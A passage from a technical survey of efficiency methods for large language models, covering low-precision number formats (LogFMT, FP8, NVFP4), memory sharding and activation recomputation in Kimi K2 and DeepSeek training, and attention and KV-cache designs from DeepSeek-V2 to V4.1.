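For each 1×128 tile, the encoder takes the logarithm of every number's absolute value and finds the minimum and maximum. One bit of the n-bit code holds the sign, and one code stands for zero. The remaining codes divide the range into equal steps:

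step = (max − min) / (2^(n−1) − 2)

Code K then stands for exp(min + step × (K − 1)), with the sign added back. DeepSeek found that the encoder should round to the nearest value on the linear scale, not the logarithmic one, to avoid bias. It also capped the range of a tile at a factor of 2^32 so that extremely small numbers don't make the steps too large.

With 8 bits, LogFMT divides a tile's range into 126 steps. If the largest number in a tile is 1,000 times the smallest, neighbouring values are about 5.6% apart, compared with 7% to 12.5% in E4M3. LogFMT's gaps widen as the tile's range grows, and at the 2^32 cap they are about 19%, wider than E4M3's.

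DeepSeek tested LogFMT on dense models of about 7 billion parameters, applying it to the outputs of each layer's branches to simulate the combine step. At 8 bits, training was more accurate than with either E4M3 or E5M2. At 10 bits, it was similar to BF16. Zhao and colleagues give no figures, and a dense model only approximates the exchange in an MoE model. A 10-bit combine would have reduced the traffic per expert from 3 bytes per dimension to 2.25.

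DeepSeek dropped LogFMT because converting to and from it was too slow. Tensor cores in Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800, cannot multiply LogFMT numbers, so the chip has to convert them back to FP8 or BF16. Encoding and decoding require more logarithms and exponentials than the chip can compute quickly, and they use many registers, the small stores that hold a thread's working values. When DeepSeek combined encoding and decoding with the all-to-all exchange, the overhead was 50–100%. If that is a share of the exchange's time, even 50% would outweigh the time saved by a 25% cut in traffic. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build compression and decompression into the hardware.

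### Gradients and weights

Expert traffic is only part of the communication in training. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, found that communication took 32% of total training time for one of its MoE models on Hopper GPUs. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company compressed the gradients that GPUs exchange in data parallelism.

Chips often sum gradients in a ring, where each chip adds its own values to a partial sum and passes it on. In BF16, every addition would round the sum again. ByteDance instead accumulates each chip's gradients in FP32 over all its micro-batches and rounds them to BF16 once. Each chip then sends each piece of its gradients directly to the chip responsible for summing that piece, which adds the values in FP32. Compared with FP32 communication, this halves the traffic, and it gave a nearly identical loss curve on a 7-billion-parameter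 MoE model. To avoid using extra memory, the software writes the BF16 values into half of the space the FP32 gradients occupied and receives incoming data in the other half.

DeepSeek-V4 uses much the same exchange for expert gradients. It adds stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors average to zero. Both methods compress data much less than the methods developers use between distant sites.

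ByteDance also sends activations in FP8 in some of its tensor-parallel training. Lowering the precision alone made the loss depart from that of BF16 training. ByteDance fixed this by using a separate scale for each token in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, a separate scale for each channel within each small group of tokens (128, for example). It then found that FP8 and BF16 gave consistent loss for a 35-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and a 176-billion-parameter model continued from a checkpoint. The training system handles most of ByteDance's large MoE jobs, including some on more than 10,000 GPUs. On H800s it was up to 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used training system, but that figure includes gains from a different parallel layout and better overlap.

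Lower-precision arithmetic does not always reduce network traffic. Blackwell chips support MXFP8, a standard format in which 32 consecutive numbers share a power-of-two scale (*KOSMOS*, 2026). Those 32 numbers must lie along the dimension that the matrix multiplication sums over, and that dimension changes in the backward pass. A chip therefore needs two versions of every weight matrix, one scaled along the rows and one along the columns. Sending both takes two bytes per weight, the same as BF16, so NVIDIA's system sends the weights in BF16 and converts them on arrival, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. DeepSeek avoids the problem by scaling weights in square blocks, which keep the same scale when the matrix is transposed.

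MXFP8 still reduces expert traffic. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) uses it for dispatch, matrix multiplication and some saved activations, while keeping the main copy of the weights in FP32.

### Four bits

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Numbers are stored in groups that share a scale, and any number smaller than 1/24 of the largest in its group becomes zero, so the groups have to be small. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, which gives every 16 numbers an FP8 scale and the whole matrix an FP32 scale. Including the FP8 scales, each number takes 4.5 bits. A GB200 multiplies in FP4 at twice its FP8 rate and four times its BF16 rate.

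NVIDIA needed several other measures to make training work. It kept about 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the model, in higher precision; training diverged when every linear layer used FP4. Before some of the multiplications, it applied a random Hadamard transform, which mixes groups of 16 numbers to spread outliers over the group. It also used square 16×16 blocks for weights and rounded gradients stochastically. The main weights, their gradients and the optimizer states remained in FP32, so NVFP4 saved arithmetic and memory traffic but did not by itself shrink the gradient exchange.

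Later tests support keeping some layers at higher precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues improved NVIDIA's method in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), but their 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when all layers were in FP4. They also found that weaker methods often looked better at first and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, which is a reason to distrust short tests. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), keeping the last four blocks of an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 reduced the extra loss from 1.34% to 0.87% at 160 billion tokens.

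NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for full-size models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The table compares the measured drawbacks.

| Format | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Baseline | Extra loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
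| FP8 | 16 billion; 230 billion | 1.33 trillion; 0.9 trillion | BF16 | under 0.25% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% near the end | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| NVFP4 | 30 billion (MoE) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | Agrusa and colleagues |
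| NVFP4 | 550 billion (MoE) | 5, 10 and 16 trillion | Short BF16 continuations | under 0.4% on average | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

The last row probably understates the harm from training in lower precision. For its baseline, NVIDIA switched copies of the partly trained model to BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and a model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better.

A higher loss has not clearly led to worse benchmark results. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap NVIDIA suspects is partly noise. When NVIDIA tried switching Nemotron 3 Super to MXFP8 late in training, the loss improved but the benchmark results did not. In a smaller model, NVFP4 also produced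 about three times as many weight gradients of exactly zero as BF16, because it rounded away gradients that were already tiny.

FP4 arithmetic requires Blackwell or later chips, so a developer with H800s or H20s can use FP4 only to save memory and bandwidth. DeepSeek-V4 applies it mainly to the experts' weights, which make up most of the model. During post-training, DeepSeek rounds the FP32 weights to MXFP4, in which 32 numbers share a scale, then converts them to FP8 for the arithmetic. This method, called quantization-aware training, adapts the model to the rounding used in deployment. In the backward pass, the gradients go directly to the FP32 weights, as if no rounding had happened.

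The conversion from FP4 to FP8 loses no information. The FP8 format E4M3 has two more exponent bits than FP4, so it can represent the differences between the small groups' scales within a 128×128 block, as long as those differences are not too large. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition, so it could reuse its FP8 training software unchanged.

When V4 generates text, for users or during reinforcement learning, it reads the FP4 weights directly. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 1.6 TB in FP8, but storing the experts in FP4 reduces that to a little over half. The arithmetic is no faster, because current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 at the same peak rate as FP8 by FP8.

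DeepSeek's account of the method does not compare the accuracy of FP4 and FP8 experts. The closest evidence is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which compares a finished model in BF16 with its NVFP4 release. Both versions solved 52.2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. The NVFP4 version scored lower than the BF16 version on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line (22.1% against 24.4%), and higher on GDPval, a set of professional tasks (19.1% against 17.2%).

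## Recomputing instead of storing: fitting Kimi K2 and DeepSeek models into 80 GB chips

Smaller number formats save memory, but training a large model still takes far more than one chip has. Developers spread the weights, gradients and optimizer states over many chips. They also discard activations and recompute them in the backward pass, or move data to the server's larger CPU memory. An H800 has the same 80 GB as an H100, so export rules did not create this problem for Chinese developers. However, the H800's slower NVLink made tensor parallelism, one of the usual remedies, unattractive.

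### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares, known as moments. *ZeRO* (2019), the origin of the sharding methods now in general use, puts the memory for training with Adam in mixed precision at 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises them:

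- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight that the chip calculates with;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a main copy of the weight in FP32, which the optimizer updates;
- 8 bytes for the two moments in FP32.

A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs 16 TB, the entire memory of 200 H800s, before it processes any tokens. Plain data parallelism would put all 16 TB on every chip.

ZeRO-1 divides the last two items, 12 of the 16 bytes, among the N chips that hold the same weights. Each chip receives the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters, updates that share, and sends the new weights to the others. The memory per parameter on each chip falls from 16 bytes to 4 + 12/N, or about 4.2 bytes with 64 chips. This adds no traffic. Without ZeRO-1, each chip already sends 2(N − 1)/N times the gradients' size to sum the gradients in a ring and give every chip the full result.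 ZeRO-1 sends the same amount, half as gradients and half as weights.

For a trillion-parameter model, 4 bytes per parameter is still 4 TB, so developers also have to split the weights and gradients across chips. ZeRO-2 shards the gradients, and ZeRO-3 shards the weights as well. Pipeline and expert parallelism also split both, by giving each chip different layers and experts.

### How much the activations take

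Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the activations that one layer has to keep for the backward pass. For a GPT-style dense model in 16-bit precision, the number of bytes is

s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

for sequences of s tokens, b sequences per micro-batch, vectors of width h and a attention heads. Of the 34, the feed-forward part accounts for 19, attention for 11 and normalisation for 4. The second term comes from the attention scores, which relate every token to every other and so grow with the square of the text's length.

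GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the second term is 80, and each layer needs 2.9 GB, so all 96 need 275 GB.

Pipeline parallelism does not reduce peak activation memory. In the standard 1F1B schedule with p stages, the first stage holds only 1/p of the layers but has to keep activations for p micro-batches, so it stores as much as the whole model would for one micro-batch. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* notes that expert parallelism also reduces the memory for parameters but not for activations.

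### Full and selective recomputation

In full recomputation, the chip saves only the input to each layer, which takes 2sbh bytes instead of the amount above. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip runs that layer forward again to recover everything else. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so an extra forward pass adds about a third to the total. Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA found that their training runs took 30–40% longer with full recomputation.

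"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" found that most recomputation was unnecessary. The attention scores take up much memory but need little arithmetic to recreate. Discarding and recomputing only those scores saves 70% of GPT-3's activation memory and adds 2.7% to its arithmetic. The paper combined this selective recomputation with sequence parallelism. Tensor parallelism leaves a full copy of some activations, such as the inputs to normalisation, on every chip. Sequence parallelism divides these among the chips by position in the text, without increasing traffic.

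The table shows the effect with tensor parallelism across eight A100s. The memory figures come from applying the paper's formulas to GPT-3, and the times are measurements of one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Activation memory per chip, GPT-3 (GB) | Forward and backward time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 56 | 19.6 |
| Sequence parallelism | 34 | 19.0 |
| Selective recomputation | 31 | 20.9 |
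| Both | 10 | 20.3 |
| Full recomputation | 5 | 27.2 |

For a 1-trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s, a training step took 94.4 seconds with full recomputation and 71.5 seconds with both methods. On 2,240 A100s, MFU for a 530-billion-parameter model rose from 42.1% to 54.2%. MFU includes only useful arithmetic, so time spent on recomputation lowers it.

Part of this result is now out of date, because attention kernels that have come into general use since then, such as FlashAttention, already recompute the attention scores during the backward pass. The second term has therefore largely disappeared from current memory budgets, but the 34 remains. In the 2022 system, tensor and sequence parallelism divided that 34 by eight. DeepSeek and Moonshot trained without tensor parallelism, so they could not divide it this way.

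### Kimi K2

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800 servers, each with 2 TB of CPU memory, or 250 GB per GPU. *Kimi K2* describes a layout that spreads one copy of the model across 256 GPUs, so that Moonshot could train on any multiple of 32 servers without changing the layout. Weights, gradients and optimizer states together take about 30 GB per GPU, of which optimizer states take 6 GB.

The optimizer states fit into those 6 GB only on large clusters. K2's optimizer, Muon, keeps one running average per parameter, while Adam keeps two. If Moonshot stores that average and the main weights in FP32, the two take 8.3 TB, which is 4 GB per GPU on 2,048 GPUs but 33 GB per GPU on 256. On small clusters, Moonshot moves some of these states to CPU memory so that it can use the same layout for small experiments and the full run.

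That leaves about 50 GB per GPU for activations, which is not enough to store them all. Each expert in K2 is a SwiGLU network. As *MoEBlaze* (2026) explains, this popular design needs more memory than older ones because it multiplies the input x by two matrices instead of one (the up-projections) and combines the results as

SiLU(xW₁) × (xW₂), where SiLU(u) = u × sigmoid(u)

A third matrix, the down-projection, then brings the result back to the model's full width. The backward pass needs the values from every step, for each of the eight experts a token uses. The table shows the sizes of these values, calculated from K2's model width of 7,168 and expert width of 2,048.

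| Activations for one token in one layer, eight experts | Size in BF16 (KB) | Moonshot's treatment | Size afterwards (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inputs | 115 | Store in FP8 | 59 |
| Up-projection outputs | 66 | Store in FP8 | 34 |
| SwiGLU outputs | 33 | Recompute | 0 |
| Down-projection outputs | 115 | Recompute | 0 |
| Total | 328 | | 93 |

For one sequence of 4,096 tokens and K2's 60 MoE layers, the first total is 81 GB and the second is 23 GB. The GPUs in the first pipeline stage have to hold at least that much. The actual requirement is higher because K2's interleaved schedule keeps extra micro-batches in progress and attention has its own activations.

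Moonshot also recomputes normalisation and the up-projections in attention. K2 uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector. Moonshot keeps the short vector and expands it again in the backward pass. By a rough count, all this recomputation adds about 9% to K2's training arithmetic, compared with a third for full recomputation.

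Most of the 9% comes from recomputing the down-projections, which Moonshot describes as optional but does as a safety margin. Early in training, the router sends far more tokens to some experts than to others, and a GPU that receives too many can run out of memory and crash the run.

Moonshot uses FP8 only for storage and calculates in higher precision, because its preliminary tests of FP8 arithmetic showed a risk of worse performance. Rounding stored activations is less risky because it affects only the gradients, since the forward pass has already used the exact values. Moonshot found no measurable increase in loss from storing activations in FP8, but it tested only at small scale and gives no figures.

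The remaining activations go to CPU memory. While a GPU computes, a separate copy engine sends out the activations from the previous micro-batch's forward pass and brings back those needed for the next backward pass. This traffic uses PCIe, the general-purpose link between a GPU and the rest of its server, which also carries data for the network cards. The two could interfere, but in Moonshot's tests the expert exchange still overlapped fully with computation.

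Moonshot could have split the model further to make room for the second copy of the weights that DualPipe needs, but more pipeline stages would have added idle time, and wider expert parallelism would have slowed the exchanges between chips.

### DeepSeek-V3's lighter version

DeepSeek-V3 has the same width, expert size and number of experts per token as K2, but DeepSeek does not report moving any activations to the CPU. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes recomputing normalisation, the MLA up-projections and the SwiGLU outputs. This adds about 3% to the training arithmetic, by the same rough count as for K2.

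Storing Adam's moments in BF16 saves another 4 bytes per parameter. That is 2.7 TB for the whole model, but only 1.3 GB per chip, because ZeRO-1 divides the moments among 2,048 chips. DeepSeek also keeps a running average of the weights in CPU memory and uses it to estimate how well the model will perform after the learning rate is lowered at the end of training. The average changes only once per step, so the CPU can update it while the GPUs work on the next step.

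### When to recompute and when to fetch

Whether to recompute an activation or fetch it from the CPU depends on how much arithmetic it takes to produce each byte. An H800's PCIe link carries at most 64 GB/s each way, and 50 GB/s is realistic. The table compares the two options for 4,096 tokens in one layer of K2, assuming the chip computes at its BF16 peak.

| Activation | Size in BF16 (MB) | Time to recompute (ms) | Time to fetch (ms) | Memory saved per second of recomputation (GB) |
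|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA keys and values | 134 | 0.07 | 2.7 | 1,930 |
| Normalisation output | 59 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1,680 |
| Down-projection outputs | 470 | 0.97 | 9.4 | 480 |
| Up-projection outputs | 268 | 1.95 | 5.4 | 140 |

Recomputing is faster in every row. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication takes 2D operations to compute and two bytes to store, where D is the length of the input vector. Fetching would be faster only if D exceeded about 19,800, and the input vectors for K2's attention and expert matrices are all far shorter than that.

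But recomputation always occupies the arithmetic units, whereas a fetch adds no time if it overlaps with other work. The PCIe link should therefore carry the activations that take longest to recompute, until it is full. Moonshot follows this order for K2, recomputing the activations in the first three rows of the table and storing those in the last. It also stores the experts' inputs, because recomputing them would require sending every token across the network again.

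Storing activations in FP8 also shortens their transfer. The stored expert activations of one layer come to 381 MB, which takes 7.6 ms to move in each direction. The arithmetic for that layer, forward and backward, takes at least 13 ms, so the transfer can overlap with it without adding time. In BF16, the transfer would take almost 15 ms.

*BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which describes MoE training on more than 10,000 GPUs, ranks methods by a similar measure, the gigabytes saved per second of added time. It finds that offloading to the CPU is usually better for operations limited by arithmetic, while recomputation is better for those limited by memory speed, such as normalisation. NVIDIA's training software could previously offload only whole layers, which contain both kinds of operation. The version described in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lets developers choose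 for each part of a layer. When NVIDIA trained a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, recomputing SwiGLU alone saved 3.8 GB per GPU.

*LazyTrain* (2026) automates this choice with a mathematical solver, which decides for each layer boundary whether to keep the activations, recompute them, or move them to CPU memory or disk. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the solver's plan keeps the activations at 34 of 37 boundaries in GPU memory, recomputes the other three and offloads nothing, although 2 TB of CPU memory was available. The plan is based on estimates, but like the arithmetic above, it suggests that a little recomputation is enough when a model nearly fits.

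*Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) reports that offloading lowered the energy per training step for models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, with the largest reductions when transfers overlapped with computation. The saving may be smaller on an H800, which connects to the CPU over PCIe, because Grace Hopper's CPU-GPU link is several times as fast.

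### Sharding for Muon, and DeepSeek-V4

Muon saves 4 bytes per parameter compared with Adam, but its states are harder to divide among GPUs. Adam updates each parameter separately, so ZeRO-1 can split its states at any point. Muon orthogonalises the running average for each weight matrix, which roughly means evening out the strength of the update in all directions. NVIDIA notes that this step needs the entire matrix, so its software assigns whole layers to individual GPUs.

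*Dion3* (2026) argues that Moonshot's success with Muon depended partly on luck. The training software of the time joined the parameters into one buffer and cut it into equal pieces, so only the few matrices split by a cut needed extra communication. Later versions dropped this arrangement. K2's many small experts also kept most matrices small, and pipeline and expert parallelism had already spread them over the GPUs. A dense model of the same size would have been much harder to train this way.

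DeepSeek switched to Muon for V4 and handles expert and non-expert weights differently. Expert weights are simple to handle because each expert's matrices are already whole on some chip. For the other weights, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a hybrid form of ZeRO that limits the number of chips sharing the training states and uses a packing algorithm to give each chip a similar load of complete matrices. Padding the loads to equal size takes less than 10% extra memory. *Motif 3* (2026) instead gathers each non-expert matrix from the chips that hold its pieces, and hides the transfer time by working on one group of matrices while the next is in transit.

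Training V4 also requires more control over recomputation than training V3 did. V4 widens the vector passed between layers into several parallel copies, a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. This produces more activations to store, so DeepSeek recomputes some of them. With standard tools, developers must either choose whole layers to recompute or write the backward pass by hand. DeepSeek's software lets them mark individual tensors (arrays of numbers), then traces how the model computed each one and repeats only the necessary operations.

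### Moving the optimizer to the CPU

*ZeRO-Offload* (2021) went further than Moonshot did with K2 and ran the optimizer itself on the CPU. The FP32 weights and Adam's moments stay in CPU memory, and the GPU holds only the 16-bit weights. Since a CPU is slow at arithmetic, the system can apply each update one step late, so the GPU continues with slightly outdated weights while the CPU calculates the update.

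This approach has become useful again as open models have grown. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2. With K2's layout, the new model's weights and gradients would take 65 GB on each of 256 GPUs, leaving little room for anything else. Tim Rots, who wrote an independent implementation of *Kimi K3*, lists among its methods FP8 storage of activations and a version of ZeRO-2 that keeps the gradient shards in CPU memory.

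Applied Compute, a US startup that trains K3 further with reinforcement learning, keeps only the BF16 weights and the data for the current tokens on its GPUs. It stores the main weights, BF16 optimizer moments and FP32 gradients in CPU memory. These take 12 bytes per parameter, or about 34 TB, while the weights on the GPUs take 5.6 TB.

Developers whose chips have more memory can avoid some of this. The LLM360 project trained *K2-V2* (2025), which is unrelated to Kimi, on H200s with 141 GB of memory and full-speed NVLink. It used tensor, sequence and data parallelism, but no pipeline parallelism. The project suggests that others consider doing the same when memory is sufficient and the batch is small, because training then runs faster.

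## Reading less memory per token: attention from DeepSeek-V2 to DeepSeek-V4

Recomputation and offloading save memory in training. When a model serves many users at once, the main burden is often the KV cache, which the chip has to read separately for each user. Developers have therefore redesigned attention to store less per token, or to read only part of what they store.

### Why larger batches stop helping

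Suppose b users each have a text of s tokens. With one number format throughout, Singh's formula for the arithmetic intensity of a decoding step becomes

b × (2P + 4 × L × q × d × s) / (P × w + 2 × b × L × k × d × s × w)

for a model with P parameters, L layers, q query heads, k key-value heads and head dimension d, at w bytes per number. The numerator counts operations and the denominator counts bytes. The weights (P × w) count only once, while the cache term grows with b just as the arithmetic does. For short texts the weights dominate, and the intensity is 2b/w, which rises with the batch. For long texts b cancels out, and the intensity approaches 2q/(k × w), the source of the figure of 8 given earlier for Llama-3-70B.

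The table applies the formula to Llama-3-70B on a B200, with 128,000 tokens of context per user.

| Users | Weights read per step (GB) | Cache read per step (GB) | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second, all users | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 42 | 23 | 44 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 140 | 336 | 59 | 135 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 140 | 1,342 | 185 | 173 | 10.3 |
| 256 | 140 | 10,737 | 1,360 | 188 | 11.2 |

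Going from one user to 32 multiplies throughput by only four. No batch can exceed 191 tokens a second, because each token requires reading 42 GB of cache at 8 TB/s. If the chip only had to read the weights, 32 users would get about 1,800 tokens a second in total. The larger batches do not fit in one B200's memory, but extra GPUs add bandwidth only in proportion to their number, so throughput per GPU does not improve. Arithmetic intensity stays far below the roughly 300 operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy.

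### Grouped-query attention

In multi-head attention, the original form, every head has its own key and value for every token. Llama-2-13B, with 40 heads in each of 40 layers, needs 819 KB of cache per token. Grouped-query attention (GQA) divides the query heads into groups, and the heads in each group share keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads in eight groups, so it needs 328 KB per token instead of the 2.6 MB it would need with multi-head attention.

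The heads in a group have different queries but share the same keys, which somewhat limits how much their attention can differ. Multi-query attention goes further and uses a single key and value for all heads. Even with GQA, Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, needs 516 KB of cache per token, or 66 GB for 128,000 tokens.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced MLA in DeepSeek-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters. Every head can build its own key and value from the one short vector in the cache. For a token whose vector is h, the model computes

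c = W_D × h

k_i = W_K,i × c and v_i = W_V,i × c, for each head i

r = RoPE(W_R × h)

Here c is the compressed (latent) vector, which has 512 numbers. RoPE, a standard way to encode word order, rotates a vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. The full key for head i consists of k_i followed by r, which has 64 numbers and is the same for all heads. The cache stores only c and r. In DeepSeek-V3, that is 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, or 70 KB per token in BF16. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5-72B and 516 KB for Llama-3.1-405B, both of which use GQA.

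Rebuilding every key and value for every new token would take a great deal of arithmetic, but the chip can avoid it by rearranging the calculation. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying its query with that token's key, and

q_i · (W_K,i × c) = (W_K,iᵀ × q_i) · c

The chip therefore transforms the query once and compares the result directly with all the cached vectors. For values, it adds up the latent vectors first and then applies W_V,i once. RoPE would prevent this shortcut because its rotation differs from token to token, so MLA keeps the position information in the separate vector r.

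MLA reads fewer bytes but does more arithmetic. Each head compares vectors of 576 numbers and adds up vectors of 512, whereas ordinary attention with V3's expanded keys and values would use 192 and 128. That is about 3.4 times as much work per cached token. This works well on an H100 or H800 because all 128 heads use the same cached numbers, so attention does about 240 operations per byte in BF16, close to those chips' balance point of 295. On an H20, arithmetic becomes the limit, which was one of StepFun's reasons for designing Step-3 differently.

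As with the routing limit, Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy figures for MLA.

### Sparse attention

With MLA, each new token still requires reading the whole cache. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep only a window of recent tokens, but Zhao and colleagues note that this compromises reasoning over long texts. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead uses DeepSeek sparse attention (DSA), which selects which cached tokens to read for each new token.

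A small component called the lightning indexer makes the choice. It stores a short index key k(s) for every earlier token s and gives that token the score

I(t, s) = sum over index heads h of w(t, h) × max(0, q(t, h) · k(s))

where the model computes the index queries q(t, h) and the weights w(t, h) from the current token t. The chip then runs full attention only on the tokens with the highest scores.

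DSA reduces memory reads and arithmetic but not storage. A token with a low score now may get a high one later, so the entire cache has to stay in memory, along with the index keys. Singh contrasts this selection with eviction, which frees memory by deleting tokens that seem unimportant. A deleted token cannot be recovered if a later question depends on it. The indexer also has to score every earlier token, so its work still grows with the length of the text, although each score takes much less computation than full attention.

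### Merging tokens in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026. V4 shortens the cache by merging neighbouring tokens. Its layers alternate between heavily compressed attention (HCA) and compressed sparse attention (CSA).

HCA is the simpler of the two. It merges every 128 tokens into one entry of 512 numbers. For each token j in the block, the model computes a candidate entry C_j and a vector of weights Z_j from the token's vector h_j. *DeepSeek-V4* defines the merged entry as

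C_j = h_j × W_KV and Z_j = h_j × W_Z

S_j = exp(Z_j + B_j) / sum over i of exp(Z_i + B_i)

entry = sum over j of S_j ⊙ C_j

B_j is a learned adjustment for the token's position in the block, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The weights sum to 1 separately for each of the 512 numbers, so an entry can take its first number mostly from one token and its second mostly from another. A text of 1 million tokens shrinks to about 7,800 entries, few enough for the chip to read all of them.

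CSA merges only four tokens into each entry, which leaves 250,000 entries at 1 million tokens. It then selects among them as DSA does. To avoid hard boundaries between groups, it computes two candidates for every token. Each entry combines the first candidates of its own four tokens with the second candidates of the previous four, so it draws on eight tokens. The indexer uses merged index keys to pick the top 1,024 entries in V4-Pro, or 512 in the smaller V4-Flash.

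In both kinds of layer, all heads share each entry and use it as both key and value. The model also keeps the most recent 128 tokens unmerged, because recent tokens usually matter most and because it could not otherwise attend to the other tokens in a block that is still incomplete.

DeepSeek estimates that at a context of 1 million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its operations per token, while V4-Flash needs 7% of the cache and 10% of the operations. Operations fall less than the cache because the total includes the feed-forward layers, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2.

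Each cache entry takes 576 bytes, with the 64 numbers that carry position information in BF16 and the other 448 in FP8. An index key takes about 64 bytes in FP4. With about 30 layers of each kind, V4-Pro's cache comes to roughly 5 GB for 1 million tokens, but each new token requires reading only about 0.64 GB of it. Three quarters of that is index keys, so the model now reads more data to search the text than to read the passages it finds.

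The design complicates training and serving. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with ordinary dense attention for the first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro for longer, before introducing sparse selection at a sequence length of 64,000 tokens.

DeepSeek saves caches to disk to reuse them for prompts with the same beginning, but the recent-token windows complicate this. Saving all the unmerged entries would take about eight times as much space as saving the merged ones. DeepSeek can instead save none of them and recompute the window. Each layer's window depends on the 128 tokens before it in the layer below, so exact reconstruction requires running about 7,800 tokens through V4-Pro's 61 layers again.

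### Sharing the cache between layers

DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reduces the cache again, to 890 bytes per token, or about a quarter of V4-Flash's. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash. It drops HCA and uses a new version of CSA in which some layers share a cache. A layer in "full" mode computes its own entries and selects among them. A layer in "reindex" mode reuses an earlier layer's entries but makes its own selection, and one in "reuse" mode reuses both the earlier layer's entries and its selection. DeepSeek argues that earlier designs with a single selection for the entire network limited the model's performance.

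The model also reduces the computation needed for searching. In the upper half of the network, the first full layer searches the whole text and selects a pool of promising entries, for example 16,384. Later layers search only that pool. As a result, lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to 1 million raises the operations per new token by only a quarter.

Prompts also take less compute to process. The upper 20 layers compute their long-range cache entries from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip those layers. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decoding. When reusing a saved cache, DeepSeek now replays only the last 128 tokens to rebuild the windows. The result is approximate, but DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of quality. DeepSeek (2026) attributed its API price cut, effective 10 September 2026, to the more efficient architecture.

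The table gives the cache per token in KB, which is also the cache for 1 million tokens in GB.

| Model | Attention | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Multi-head | 819 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | GQA | 516 |
| DeepSeek-V1 | GQA | 389 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MLA | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MLA with sparse selection | about 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CSA and HCA | about 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CSA and HCA | about 3.6 |
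| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | CSA shared between layers | 0.89 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the entry sizes and DeepSeek's ratios. The first four rows assume BF16, while the later models store most of the cache in 8 or 4 bits, so part of the decline comes from lower-precision number formats.

### Fewer bits per cached number

Developers can also shrink an existing model's cache by rounding the stored keys and values, which is called KV quantization. Keys are harder to round than values because a few of their channels, or dimensions, regularly hold very large numbers. The KIVI method therefore gives each key channel its own scale but scales values token by token. It also keeps the keys and values of the most recent tokens at full precision.

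The speedup depends on how much of the memory traffic is cache. For Llama-3-70B with 128,000 tokens per user, Singh calculates that a 2-bit cache makes decoding at most 1.25 times as fast for one user and 4.8 times as fast for 32. Those figures exclude the time spent converting the 2-bit values back to higher precision. In measurements Singh cites from QServe, a serving system, conversion on the chip's general-purpose cores added 20–90% to the running time.

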